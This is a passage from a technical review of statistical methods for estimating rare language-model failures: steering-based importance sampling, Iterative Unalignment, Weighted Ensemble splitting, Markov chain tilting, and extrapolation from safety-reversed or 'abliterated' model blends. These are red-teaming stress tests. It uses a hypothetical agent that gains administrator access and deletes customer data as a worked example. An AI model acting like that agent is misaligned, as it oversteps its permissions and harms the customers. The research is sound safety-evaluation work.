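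To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues adapted the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for finding a proposal close to the ideal one.

1. They draw answers from proposals with randomly chosen settings, and a judge labels the answers.
2. They weight each failing answer by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the random proposals.
3. For every candidate combination of settings, they calculate how probable the weighted failures would be.
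4. They select the combination with the highest weighted average log-probability.

Step 3 needs no new sampling because the same answers are used to compare all the candidates. In the main experiment, Angell and colleagues selected the settings on 10% of the requests and used a single proposal per target model for all requests. The selected proposal had a lower mean squared error than alternatives with other steering strengths. But the selection is based only on failures that turned up in step 1, so a kind of failure that none of the random proposals produced would not affect the choice.

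### How well steering worked

In their main test, Angell and colleagues used the same StrongREJECT requests and five models as in their repeated-sampling experiment. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 proposal answers with one from 10,000 direct answers, and the two generally agreed. They report that importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of around one in 10,000. At that risk, a direct sample of 500 would contain no failures 95% of the time.

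The saving is the ratio of 10,000 direct answers to the 1,000 or 500 drawn from the proposal. The gain in precision could be larger or smaller, because direct estimates of rare failures are very uncertain. A single failure in 10,000 answers is compatible with any risk between about 0.00025% and 0.056%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests whose direct estimate was zero. At a true risk of one in 10,000, this would exclude 37% of samples of 10,000 direct answers, and the rest would overestimate the risk by 58% on average. The experiment is therefore better evidence for risks near one in 1,000 than near one in 10,000.

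The experiment does not directly check estimates below that range. Phi-4's estimated risk on one request for ways to demean someone because of their gender was 5 in a trillion. That estimate could be right, but it could also be too low if the samples from the proposal included only harmful answers that Phi-4 would almost never write and missed the more likely ones. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero on the same request but 14% on a reworded version.

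Angell and colleagues also tested sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and hallucination (making up facts), two failures that ordinary questions can cause. They put 20 leading questions for each failure to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, a fictional animal that some answers described as real. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted as a failure only if it scored at least 50 out of 100 on both. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination on these questions.

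### False alarms and other limits of steering

Importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's false alarms, and in a small sample a single one can greatly inflate the estimate. In the first example, a real failure has a weight of 0.001, while a clean answer has an average weight of about 1.1. So one false alarm among 500 draws would add about 0.22 percentage points to the estimate, 22 times the true query risk.

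The weights do make such mistakes easier to find. People can reread the flagged answers starting with the highest-weighted ones, which contribute most to the estimate. In the example, they would have only about 50 answers to check.

The method requires access to the target model's internal activity, which outside testers of a closed model usually lack. It also requires failing examples to build and adjust the proposal, and Yang and colleagues point out that finding these can itself be a rare-event problem. A tester can sometimes collect failing examples from another prompt or model, but a proposal based on these examples may miss failures specific to the target.

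Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that don't reason at length before responding, but they also describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and conversations. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include the reasoning tokens as well as the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. In a conversation with a simulated user, the user's messages cancel out of the weight as long as the same simulator responds to both models. The weight is then a product over all the model's turns, so the problem of compounding ratios returns in long conversations.

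### Iterative Unalignment

Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues' method, trains the proposal model without any failing examples. The proposal starts as a copy of the target model, and training gradually changes the proposal's parameters while the target stays fixed.

Training can't rely on the yes-or-no definition of a failure, because almost every early sample would be labelled 0 and give no indication of what to change. Yang and colleagues therefore add a surrogate, a score that varies smoothly with the model's weights and tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. The yes-or-no definition still determines what the final estimate counts. For a set of B sampled outputs, training increases

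J = (1/B) Σ [S(yᵢ) − λR(yᵢ)]

where S is the surrogate, R is a penalty for moving away from the target model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty, or regulariser, is a sum over the positions in the output:

R(y) = Σ_t KL(Q(· | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁) ‖ P(· | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁))

The penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token at each position, so even outputs without a failure provide information. Yang and colleagues chose this penalty over one based on χ², although χ² appears in the variance. The largest contributions to χ² come from outputs that the proposal rarely produces, so most batches miss them and make the coverage look better than it is.

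The right penalty strength, λ, changes during training. If λ is too low, the proposal concentrates on a few ways of failing and the estimate is far too low, but if λ is too high, failures stay rare. Iterative Unalignment adjusts λ automatically using the effective sample size, raising λ when the importance weights become too uneven and lowering it when they are more even than necessary. It calculates the effective sample size from all the outputs while fewer than 10% of them are failures, and from only the failures after that. After training, the tester freezes the proposal and estimates the failure rate from fresh samples.

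A surrogate can be broader than the failure it stands for. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive command. A surrogate that responds only to the command would also favour harmless attempts to issue it without the permissions. Those attempts use up samples, but the yes-or-no definition of failure excludes them from the estimate. A surrogate that is too narrow is more dangerous because it can leave out whole kinds of failure, which the penalty can't restore.

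### Tests on events with known probabilities

To test whether estimates of extremely rare events are accurate, Yang and colleagues needed events whose true probabilities they could calculate by other means. They used 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of a particular token in a short story opening. For example, GPT-2 Small includes the token "Sorceress" in the 50 tokens after "Once upon a time" about six times in 100,000.

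A token's probability is much easier to measure than that of a general failure. At every position in an ordinary rollout, the model calculates the probability that the token comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate, even if the token never appears at all:

reference estimate = Σ_t P(token | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁) × [1 if the token has not yet appeared, otherwise 0]

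About a million rollouts were enough to estimate the probability of Gemma-2's rarest event, roughly one in a billion, with a relative standard error of 1.3%. Counting occurrences would take about 100 billion rollouts to get that error down to even 10%.

Mean squared error can be misleading for rare failures because it penalises large overestimates heavily, while the squared error of an underestimate can never exceed the square of the true value. A method that always returned zero would have a lower mean squared error than direct sampling whenever direct sampling was expected to find fewer than one failure. Yang and colleagues found that the event with their worst estimates, which were mostly too low, showed the largest improvement in mean squared error. They instead compared methods by how many rollouts each needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a given factor of the true value.

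The table gives the results for a factor of ten on GPT-2 Small. Each row is a geometric mean over ten token events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. The times for Iterative Unalignment include training.

| Length of output | Direct rollouts | Iterative Unalignment rollouts | Direct GPU time | Iterative Unalignment GPU time | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
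| 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 | 4.7 days | 4 minutes | 1,750 times |
| 30 tokens | 77 million | 255 | 12.4 days | 11 minutes | 1,660 times |
| 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 | 24.5 days | 37 minutes | 949 times |

The average saving for these events stayed above 800 times at every accuracy level shown, the strictest of which required estimates to be within a factor of about three. With 128 rollouts after training, the 95th-percentile error for GPT-2 Small events rarer than one in 10 million averaged a factor of about 15. Estimates with that much error can distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion, but they can't show whether a repair has halved the failure rate.

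Savings were much smaller for events that required three tokens. The next table shows results for GPT-2 Small at the same accuracy.

| Event in 10 tokens | Probability | Saving in rollouts | Saving in compute, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "people" in that order | 1 in 9,700 | 113 times | 0.42 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
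| "the", "was", "village" in any order | 1 in 12,400 | 58 times | 0.56 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 1 in 269,000 | 196 times | 11 times |

A saving below 1 means that direct sampling took less computation. For 10-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, training the proposal for a single-token event takes as long as about 46,000 direct rollouts. Direct sampling needs about 3/p rollouts for this accuracy, so training the proposal reduces total computation only for events rarer than about one in 15,000. Angell and colleagues' approach needs much less preparation and may suit more common failures better if failing examples are available. The two papers did not compare their methods directly, so their reported savings don't show which is more efficient on the same failure.

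Events whose parts can happen in any order were harder than ordered sequences, which fits the concern about coverage. The proposal has to make every order more likely by a similar factor, or its samples will under-cover part of the event.

### From controlled events to agent failures

The token events test whether training can keep the importance weights stable when the surrogate is already good. For a single token, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that token, so it responds to every way the event can happen. Yang and colleagues chose informative surrogates to isolate the problem of learning a proposal. A tester who wants to know how often an agent loses data has no equally informative surrogate. For example, a surrogate based on delete commands would miss data lost through overwriting, a faulty script or a misread instruction.

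In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues trained one proposal to produce the token "connect" and used it to estimate the probabilities of related events. The error grew when other tokens also counted as the event, and when the event required additional tokens. A surrogate for a real failure would probably differ from it in both ways, and the tester would not know by how much.

Agent runs are also far longer than 50 tokens. If the proposal's divergence averages only 0.001 per token, a run of 10,000 tokens has a total divergence of 10, which again means about 22,000 draws by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule. Tool responses cancel out of the weight if the environment behaves the same way for both models, but every token the agent writes still counts. Changing the model for only part of a run would limit the total divergence but could miss failures that start elsewhere.

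A tester who estimates that a real agent has a particular failure once in a billion runs has no known answer to check that estimate against. Direct sampling can confirm the method on failures that occur once in 1,000 runs, but a proposal that covers those well may not cover rarer ones. The tester can partly check the estimate by building several proposals from different surrogates and comparing their results. If the estimates differ by more than their errors allow, at least one proposal is missing some failures, though all of them could miss the same kind and still agree.

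Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that training a proposal is itself an obstacle. Their alternative samples only from the original model and gives more of the sampling budget to partial answers that appear likely to end in failure.

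## Following promising partial answers without altering the model

Splitting leaves the target model unchanged and varies how many continuations each partial answer gets. Importance sampling, by contrast, changes the model to make failures more common, and a poorly chosen change can miss whole kinds of failure. Splitting suits failures that happen in stages, each much more likely than the failure as a whole. The tester generates answers piece by piece, copies those that have come closer to failing, and gives each copy a smaller probability weight so that the estimate stays unbiased. The same method works on prompts when the tester is searching for rare inputs.

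### A failure in three stages

Suppose an agent can delete a customer's data only by gaining administrator access, opening the customer's folder, and then running a delete command. Each stage has a 1% chance of happening once the previous one has happened, so the query risk is one in a million. Splitting could estimate this risk.

1. The tester starts 1,000 runs, each with a weight of 1/1,000. About 10 gain access, and the tester stops the rest.
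2. The tester makes 100 copies of each of the 10, each with a weight of 1/100,000, and continues all 1,000 copies. About 10 open the folder.
3. The tester makes 100 copies of each of those, each with a weight of 1/10,000,000. About 10 run the delete command.

The weights of the 10 failures add up to one in a million. If the stages are equally long, they take about as much computation as 1,000 full runs. The relative standard error is 57%, which direct sampling would need about 3 million runs to match. With 30,000 runs at each stage, the error falls to 10%, which would take 100 million direct runs.

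Copying partial answers reduces the sampling needed only when the failure's improbability is spread over several stages. If the agent deleted the data through a single one-in-a-million choice, there would be no intermediate stage at which to make copies.

The method also depends on the runs at each stage having similar chances of reaching the next. Suppose that one in 100 of the runs that gain access will open the folder, because of a plan the agent wrote at the start, and the other 99 never will. The overall chance of passing the second stage is still 1%. But the 1,000 copies come from only 10 different beginnings, and 90% of the time none of the 10 contains the plan, so the estimate is zero. When one does, the estimate is usually about ten times too high.

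The best measure of a partial answer's progress would therefore be its probability of ending in failure. Yang and colleagues point out that before the first token this probability is the query risk itself, so calculating the measure requires solving the original problem. Training a model to predict it from ordinary rollouts doesn't avoid the difficulty, because almost none of those rollouts fail, so testers have to use rougher signals.

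### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Weighted Ensemble sampling is a form of splitting that Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models.

1. The method starts with N empty answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. The target model extends every answer by a fixed number of tokens, and the weights stay the same.
3. The method sorts the partial answers into groups that should have similar chances of ending in failure.
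4. It divides N places about equally among the groups. It fills each group's places by drawing from that group's partial answers at random, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. The copies share the group's total weight equally.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 at regular intervals. Once the answers are complete, it adds up the weights of those that the judge labels as failures.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 equally weighted partial answers fall into an ordinary group and 10 into a promising one, and each group gets 500 places. The method fills the promising group's places by copying each of its answers about 50 times. It splits the group's total weight of 0.01 equally among the copies, so each has a weight of 0.00002. The ordinary group shrinks to 500 answers with a weight of 0.00198 each. The promising answers gain places because their group had few members, not because the method explicitly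 favours them.

Liu and colleagues first use k-means clustering to group partial answers with similar internal model activations, which other research has found to carry early signs of whether an answer will be safe. Applying the judge's score to the unfinished text gives little information at this stage, because most partial answers look harmless early on, whatever follows. After a set number of tokens, the method switches to grouping by score, with finer divisions among the higher scores.

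### Why any grouping is unbiased but a poor one is useless

Take a partial answer of weight q in a group with total weight W and n places. Each place goes to this answer with probability q/W and carries a weight of W/n, so the expected total weight of its copies is

n × (q/W) × (W/n) = q

Copying and dropping therefore leave each answer's expected weight unchanged. Extending an answer with the target model also leaves its probability of ending in failure unchanged on average. So the sum of each answer's weight times that probability has the same expected value throughout the run. This sum equals the query risk at the start and the estimate at the end, which means the estimate's expected value is the query risk. This holds even if the groups are random or change during the run, as long as the grouping uses only what the method has generated so far.

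The grouping does affect the variance. In each group, copying and dropping add

W²V/n

where V is the variance, among the group's members, of the probability of ending in failure. If all members have the same probability, V is zero and it doesn't matter which ones the method drops. If one promising answer sits among hundreds of hopeless ones, the draw will often lose it.

Liu and colleagues also derive the best division of places among groups, which is in proportion to W√H, where H is the variance of the failure probability after the next extension among answers that start from the same group. The rule has the same form as Neyman allocation and likewise requires variances that the tester doesn't know. Giving each group the same number of places is a practical substitute, but extra groups can then increase the variance. For example, splitting a group into parts with 99% and 1% of its weight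 nearly doubles that step's contribution to the variance if both parts have the same H, because half the places go to 1% of the weight.

### Results on a small story model

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. They counted a 20-token continuation as a failure if a toxicity classifier scored it above a threshold. For a prompt about a girl opening an old cabinet, they estimated a reference rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ from roughly a million direct samples. Each method could use up to 14,336 samples per run, and the experiment covered 40 runs.

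The table gives estimates per 100,000 answers. The gain is the number of direct samples that would match one sample from the method. The direct-sampling row and the gains for the two proposal methods are calculated with the variance formula that Liu and colleagues used for the other gains.

| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
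| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 3, then score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 3 and final layer, then score | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 4 average, then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
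| Angell and colleagues' activation steering | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.63 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.47 |

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo learns a function that guides the model towards failure as it generates text. Both this method and activation steering used 10,240 of their samples to build the proposal.

The best Weighted Ensemble means are within 1% to 4% of the reference, but that agreement is partly luck. The reference is based on about 13 failures, which are compatible with any rate from 0.7 to 2.1 per 100,000. A mean over 40 runs also has a standard error of about 25% here, and the three groupings that use activations were selected from a larger set.

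A tester would normally do one run, and the standard deviation for a single run is larger than the estimate. The best grouping was about as precise as direct sampling with twice as many samples. Its clearer advantage was that it nearly always found some failures, whereas a direct sample of the same size would find none 84% of the time.

Finding more failures did not always make the estimates more precise. With groups based on the score alone, 97% of the final answers were failures, yet the estimates varied more than those from direct sampling would have. The effective sample size, about 750 for the best grouping, was also misleading. It would correspond to an error of around 4% if the failures were independent, but many of them continued from copies of the same few beginnings.

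### Results on larger models

The tests on larger models used harmful requests from StrongREJECT, and failures were much more common. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B from five runs of 1,024 samples each. The last column is the standard deviation that direct sampling would have with the same number of answers.

| Category | Rate in 10,000 direct samples | Weighted Ensemble estimate | Standard deviation of direct sampling |
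|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% ± 0.07% | 0.16% |
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% ± 0.52% | 0.50% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% ± 0.76% | 0.60% |

Weighted Ensemble had smaller errors than the two proposal methods in all three categories. Its mean estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for activation steering and 54% to 100% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. But the proposal methods had only 256 samples left for estimation after training. Angell and colleagues originally used one proposal for all requests to a model, which shares the training across requests.

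Direct sampling is the harder baseline to beat. Weighted Ensemble's estimates varied less than direct sampling's only for illegal goods, and five runs are too few to measure that variation well. For hate and harassment, only 2.3% of Weighted Ensemble's final answers were failures, a lower share than the target model produces without copying. These results therefore give little evidence about failures that occur once in a million answers.

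A related experiment by Yang and colleagues did reach such rates. They repeatedly copied and dropped partial answers from GPT-2 Small according to how likely a target token was over the next two steps. On ten events with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, the method was only 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling. The copying concentrated on a few high-scoring beginnings, which left too little variety to find other ways of reaching the event. Unlike Weighted Ensemble, the method had no groups to protect low-scoring answers, so the result doesn't rule out Weighted Ensemble, but the same loss of variety can occur in any form of splitting.

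### Widening the definition after sampling

Developers sometimes broaden their definition of a failure after a test, such as when a new safety policy covers more kinds of answer. With Weighted Ensemble, they can apply the new definition to the saved answers and add up the weights again. The estimate remains unbiased because the unaltered model generated every token, and the old definition only affected how partial answers were grouped.

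Samples from a proposal model are harder to reuse. A proposal trained on the old definition may almost never produce the newly included failures, and an ideal one would never produce them. Let ρ be the newly included failures' share of the new failure rate, and η the probability that the proposal produces one. With N samples, the squared relative standard error is at least

(ρ²/η − 1)/N

If new failures account for half the failure rate and the proposal produces them once in 10,000 samples, then the relative standard error with 4,096 samples is at least 78%. As with any under-coverage, the sample may show no sign of the problem.

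Liu and colleagues tested this on another story prompt by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling. The table gives estimates per 100,000 answers.

| Method | Original threshold, 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reference | 4.39 | 6.58 | 12.2 | 28.9 |
| Weighted Ensemble, layer 4 average, then score | 4.23 | 6.77 | 12.1 | 28.5 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 4.41 | 6.95 | 11.8 | 33.0 |
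| Activation steering | 4.53 | 5.25 | 7.79 | 12.1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 4.72 | 5.53 | 7.65 | 11.3 |

All four methods did well on the original definition, but at the lowest threshold the proposal methods missed about 60% of the failure rate. Lowering a threshold is a fairly easy change for Weighted Ensemble, since the added failures resemble the old ones and are more common. If a test for insults were expanded to include dangerous medical advice, the saved answers would still give an unbiased estimate, but the method might have dropped most of the answers containing such advice early on. The estimate could then be less precise than one from a direct sample of the same size.

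### Editing whole answers with a Markov chain

Dorman and colleagues also generate text with the unaltered model, but they repeatedly edit complete answers instead of copying partial ones. Their method needs a score s(y) that rises as an answer gets closer to the behaviour of interest. It uses the score to define a tilted distribution:

P_λ(y) = P(y) e^(λs(y))/Z(λ)

A larger λ puts more probability on high-scoring answers. Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The tilt doesn't change the relative probabilities of answers with the same score.

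Sampling directly from a tilted distribution is impractical, so the method builds a Markov chain, a sequence in which each answer depends only on the one before. At each step, it cuts the current answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The new version replaces the old one if its score is higher. If its score is lower by d, a standard acceptance rule for answers of fixed length accepts it with probability e^(−λd), so at λ = 1 a 2-point drop is accepted 14% of the time. After enough steps, the answers in the chain follow the tilted distribution.

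The method runs chains at several values of λ and combines their answers with a weight for each:

w(y) = 1/Σ_k [α_k e^(λ_k s(y))/Z(λ_k)]

where α_k is the share of answers sampled at tilt λ_k. The constants Z(λ_k) are unknown, but they satisfy a set of simultaneous equations that the method solves using the same samples. The target model's own probabilities cancel out of the weight. A tester therefore needs no access to the model's parameters or token probabilities, only a way to make it continue a partial answer. Unlike Weighted Ensemble, the method guarantees the right answer only in the limit of long chains.

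Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M with one fixed prompt and continuations of 100 tokens. One of their scores was the automated readability index, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the school grade needed to understand a text. Very hard text counts as a kind of failure for a model meant to write for small children. They compared the chains with 4.2 million direct samples, using about 400 million generated tokens for each method.

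Direct sampling left many of the extreme score ranges empty. The chains produced samples in those ranges and estimated probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could, with much narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimates. But in the far tails, doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates by nearly 100%. Dorman and colleagues conclude that these estimates are probably right only to the order of magnitude, and they had no independent reference to check them against.

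Many of the hardest-to-read texts the chains produced repeated a syllable, as in a story about a friend called "Trurururu", and the model gave some of these texts a high probability. Counting repeated tokens could therefore serve as an early filter that takes little compute. A chain that reached one of these texts rarely accepted another edit, which was one reason for capping the readability score at 15.

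### Where the Markov chain found nothing

Yang and colleagues tested the Markov chain method on five single-token events with known probabilities, in 10-token outputs from GPT-2 Small. For the score, they used the same surrogate that guides Iterative Unalignment on such events. Running the chains for 128,000 samples per event took, by a conservative estimate, 1.38 times as much computing time as running Iterative Unalignment and training its proposal.

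| True probability | Share of chain samples with the event | Markov chain estimate | Iterative Unalignment estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The chains worked for the two more common events but never produced the other three. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the local edits, which can make it hard to reach isolated groups of answers that contain the event.

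The tilts may also have been too weak. They ran from 0.1 to 1.0 for every event, without tuning. They made the first event only 1.7 times as common as in direct sampling, and the second about six times as common. Even a tenfold increase would have given only about two occurrences of the third event in 128,000 samples. Stronger tilts might have produced it, but they also make a chain more likely to get stuck.

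A tester without a known probability to compare against could easily miss such a failure. Testers usually compare several chains and accept them if they have settled on similar scores. Yang and colleagues warn that chains can pass this check without ever reaching the event.

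## Extrapolating from a version of the model that fails more often

A developer who has trained a model to fail less often usually still has the version from before that training. The developer can blend the two versions' token probabilities to create a continuous family of models that runs from the safer version to the less safe one and beyond. They can then measure the failure rate in the models that fail often and extend the trend to estimate the rate for the safer version, whose failures are too rare to count.

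Engineers use similar methods for hardware. In *Fast Statistical Analysis of Rare Circuit Failure Events via Scaled-Sigma Sampling*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2015) exaggerate the random variation in simulated circuits until failures are common, then use a formula to estimate the failure rate at the normal level of variation. *Reliability of Technical Systems Estimated by Enhanced Monte Carlo Simulation* (2018) applies the idea to large technical systems.

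The versions for language models mostly estimate the query risk of one prompt. Extrapolating from a few test prompts to the many that arrive after release is a separate problem.

### Blending two versions of a model

Let M be the earlier version and N the later, safer one. At each position in the answer, the blended model gives the next token u a probability p_α(u), where

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α[log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z_α

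Z_α is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives N, and setting it to 0 gives M. Positive values go past M, further in the direction that reverses the safety training. For each token, the software runs both models and samples from the blend. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses a similar blend to imitate stronger or weaker alignment training without retraining, and notes that blending doubles the time and memory needed to generate text.

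Suppose a model chooses between a secure and an insecure function at one point in its code, and fails if it picks the insecure one. M picks the insecure function 1% of the time, and N picks it 0.1% of the time.

| α | Failure rate | Estimate for N from a straight line drawn here |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (model N) | 0.1% | |
| 0 (model M) | 1% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 9.3% | 0.14% |
| 2 | 51% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 91% | 40% |

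Each step in α multiplies the odds of the insecure function by about 10. Odds and probabilities are nearly equal while failures are rare, so the logarithm of the failure rate plotted against α is almost a straight line. The line flattens, or saturates, as the rate approaches 100%. The last column shows the estimate from extending the slope at each α back to N. This estimate is close to the true rate when the failure rate at α is 9%, but 17 times too high when it is 51%.

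### From finding failures to estimating their rate

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) uses such a blend to find rare failures. Goodfire, an AI research company, was looking for harm that training had introduced, so it exaggerated the effect of training instead of reversing it. In one experiment, it trained Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The trained model gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about a husband in about one rollout in 10,000. Amplification raised the rate to one in 30.

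The method can also give early warning of failures that appear later in training. Goodfire tested a harmful request on OLMo 2 1B during reinforcement learning. After 5% of the training, the model refused in all 50,000 rollouts, but an amplified version complied in one of every 25. The fully trained model complied in one of every 100.

Amplification inflates how often a behaviour appears, so the figure of one in 25 does not estimate either model's failure rate. For this reason, Goodfire describes the method as a way to detect behaviours, not to measure how common they are. The amount of inflation depends on α, which has no common scale. Goodfire used 0.3 in the first experiment and 20 in the second.

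Logit-path extrapolation, introduced in 2026, uses the blend to estimate the target model's failure rate. Its developers blended Qwen 3 4B, the target model, with an "abliterated" copy, from which the internal direction associated with refusing had been removed.

1. Starting near the target, they sampled 10 answers at each of a series of blends, moving towards the abliterated copy until at least half the answers complied with a harmful request.
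2. They then worked back towards the target, sampling 13 to 100 answers at each blend, and stopped when none complied.
3. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the compliance rates and extended it to the target.

The developers report that this method needed up to 30 times fewer rollouts than direct sampling, but the figure is for sorting prompts, not measuring rates. They selected prompts from the HarmBench benchmark on which the target never complied in 100 rollouts, then divided them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random prompt from the complying group above one from the other group. A method can rank prompts well even if all its estimates are ten times too high. The grouping is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes, since one false alarm in 100,000 answers puts a prompt in the complying group.

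The method also did better than importance sampling in this test. However, the importance sampling used the abliterated copy itself as the proposal model, whereas Angell and colleagues tune theirs to stay close to the target. The developers acknowledge that the method needs a related model that fails more often, and that the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

### Choosing where to measure without labels

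Fitting a line uses up labels at several blends, some of them only to find out where the line is straight. Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), the method that Reichherzer and colleagues developed, spends all its labels at a single blend, called the anchor. It chooses the anchor by measuring how far each blend has moved from M:

D(α) = average of log[p_α(y)/p_M(y)] over answers y drawn from the blend

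This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the blend from M. The software calculates it from token probabilities, so nobody has to judge the answers.

The divergence is informative about failures because the model has to change a lot for a rare event to become common. Suppose amplification changed how often the model fails but not the relative frequencies of answers among the failures or among the non-failures. D would then depend only on the blend's failure rate and M's failure rate, q. Once every answer was a failure, D would level off at log(1/q), which is 9.2 if q is one in 10,000. ALE takes the plateau's height from the unlabelled samples and uses it to convert every other value of D into an approximate failure rate.

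In practice, amplification also changes which failures the model writes, and this raises the plateau. The approximate rates are therefore too inaccurate to use as the final estimate, but they show where the log failure rate is roughly linear in α. ALE finds runs of three neighbouring intervals with nearly equal slopes, picks the run at the highest α, and places the anchor at its upper end. This gives as many failures as possible before the curve bends.

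The main example is the Qwen3-8B model that Reichherzer and colleagues trained to compare secret tokens securely. They first picked out a straight stretch by eye, from α = 3.0 to 4.5, using labelled samples. With 128 unlabelled answers per blend, ALE selected the same stretch and placed the anchor at 4.5.

### A rate and a slope from one batch

At the anchor, 124 of 1,024 rollouts failed, a rate of 12.1%. A line also needs a slope, which would normally require a measurement at a second blend, but ALE gets it from the token probabilities of the 124 failures.

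The failure rate at a given α is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers. When α rises slightly, each answer's probability changes by some percentage, and the percentage change in the sum is the average of these changes, weighted by how likely each answer is. Failures sampled at the anchor already occur in those proportions, so a plain average over them estimates the slope. In symbols, with P(α) for the failure rate,

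d log P(α)/dα = E[G(y) | y is a failure]

Reichherzer and colleagues call this the failure-conditioned score identity. G(y) is the answer's score, the rate at which the logarithm of its probability changes with α. It is a sum over the answer's tokens:

G(y) = Σ_t [d(y_t) − average of d over the blend's next-token probabilities], where d(u) = log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)

In the insecure-function example, d is 2.30 for the insecure choice and −0.01 for the secure one. At α = 1 the average of d is 0.20, so the score of a failure is 2.10, which is the slope of the curve at that point.

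With an observed rate P̂* and an average score ŝ at the anchor α*, the estimate for any lower value β is

P̂(β) = P̂* × e^((β − α*)ŝ)

Suppose the 124 failures had an average score of 1.7, a figure invented for illustration. The trained model is 5.5 units below the anchor, so its estimated failure rate would be 0.121 × e^(−9.35), or about one in 95,000. The same batch also gives an estimate for the earlier version, which is 4.5 units below the anchor and would fail about once in 17,000 answers.

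Extrapolating this far magnifies any error in the slope. If the true slope were 1.8 instead of 1.7, the estimate for the trained model would be too high by a factor of 1.7. By comparison, the relative standard error of the 12.1% figure is about 8%.

ALE gives no estimate if the batch has fewer than two failures, if the slope is not positive, or if more than half the rollouts fail. A failure rate above half suggests that the anchor is too close to saturation.

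### How accurate the estimates were

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 targets, each pairing one version of Qwen3-8B with one coding prompt. Twenty-nine targets involved short expressions like the token comparison. The other 12 involved whole functions from CWEval, a benchmark that runs code to test whether it works and is secure. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41 targets, at rates down to a few in 100,000.

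The direct counts are themselves uncertain. Every target had at least five observed failures, but five failures are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 2.3 times the observed one. Requiring at least five failures also excludes the rarest kinds of failure, so the comparison can't show whether the method works at a rate of one in a million.

The 41 estimates also exclude one pair of models for which ALE gave no estimate, because 698 of the 1,024 rollouts at the anchor failed, which is above the 50% limit. Without that limit, ALE's two estimates for this pair would have been 11 and 71 times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues added the limit after they had the direct counts for this pair. Counting those two estimates as misses would make the result 37 of 43.

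A stricter rule for choosing the anchor made the method more dependable. In a separate run, the method gave estimates for 30 of 35 short-expression targets, and all 30 were within a factor of three of the direct count.

ALE also used labels more efficiently than fitting a line did. On 32 targets, ALE's median error was a factor of 1.35 with 1,024 labels at a single anchor, compared with 2.11 when the same number of labels was split among four blends to fit a line. Direct sampling with 1,024 rollouts per target found no failures for 30 of 49 targets.

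### When the line bends

All these estimates assume that the log failure rate is close to a straight line from the anchor to the target. The blending formula doesn't guarantee this. It makes the log-odds between two tokens change linearly at a fixed point in a fixed text, but a failure rate adds up many different texts. Reichherzer and colleagues derive the curvature:

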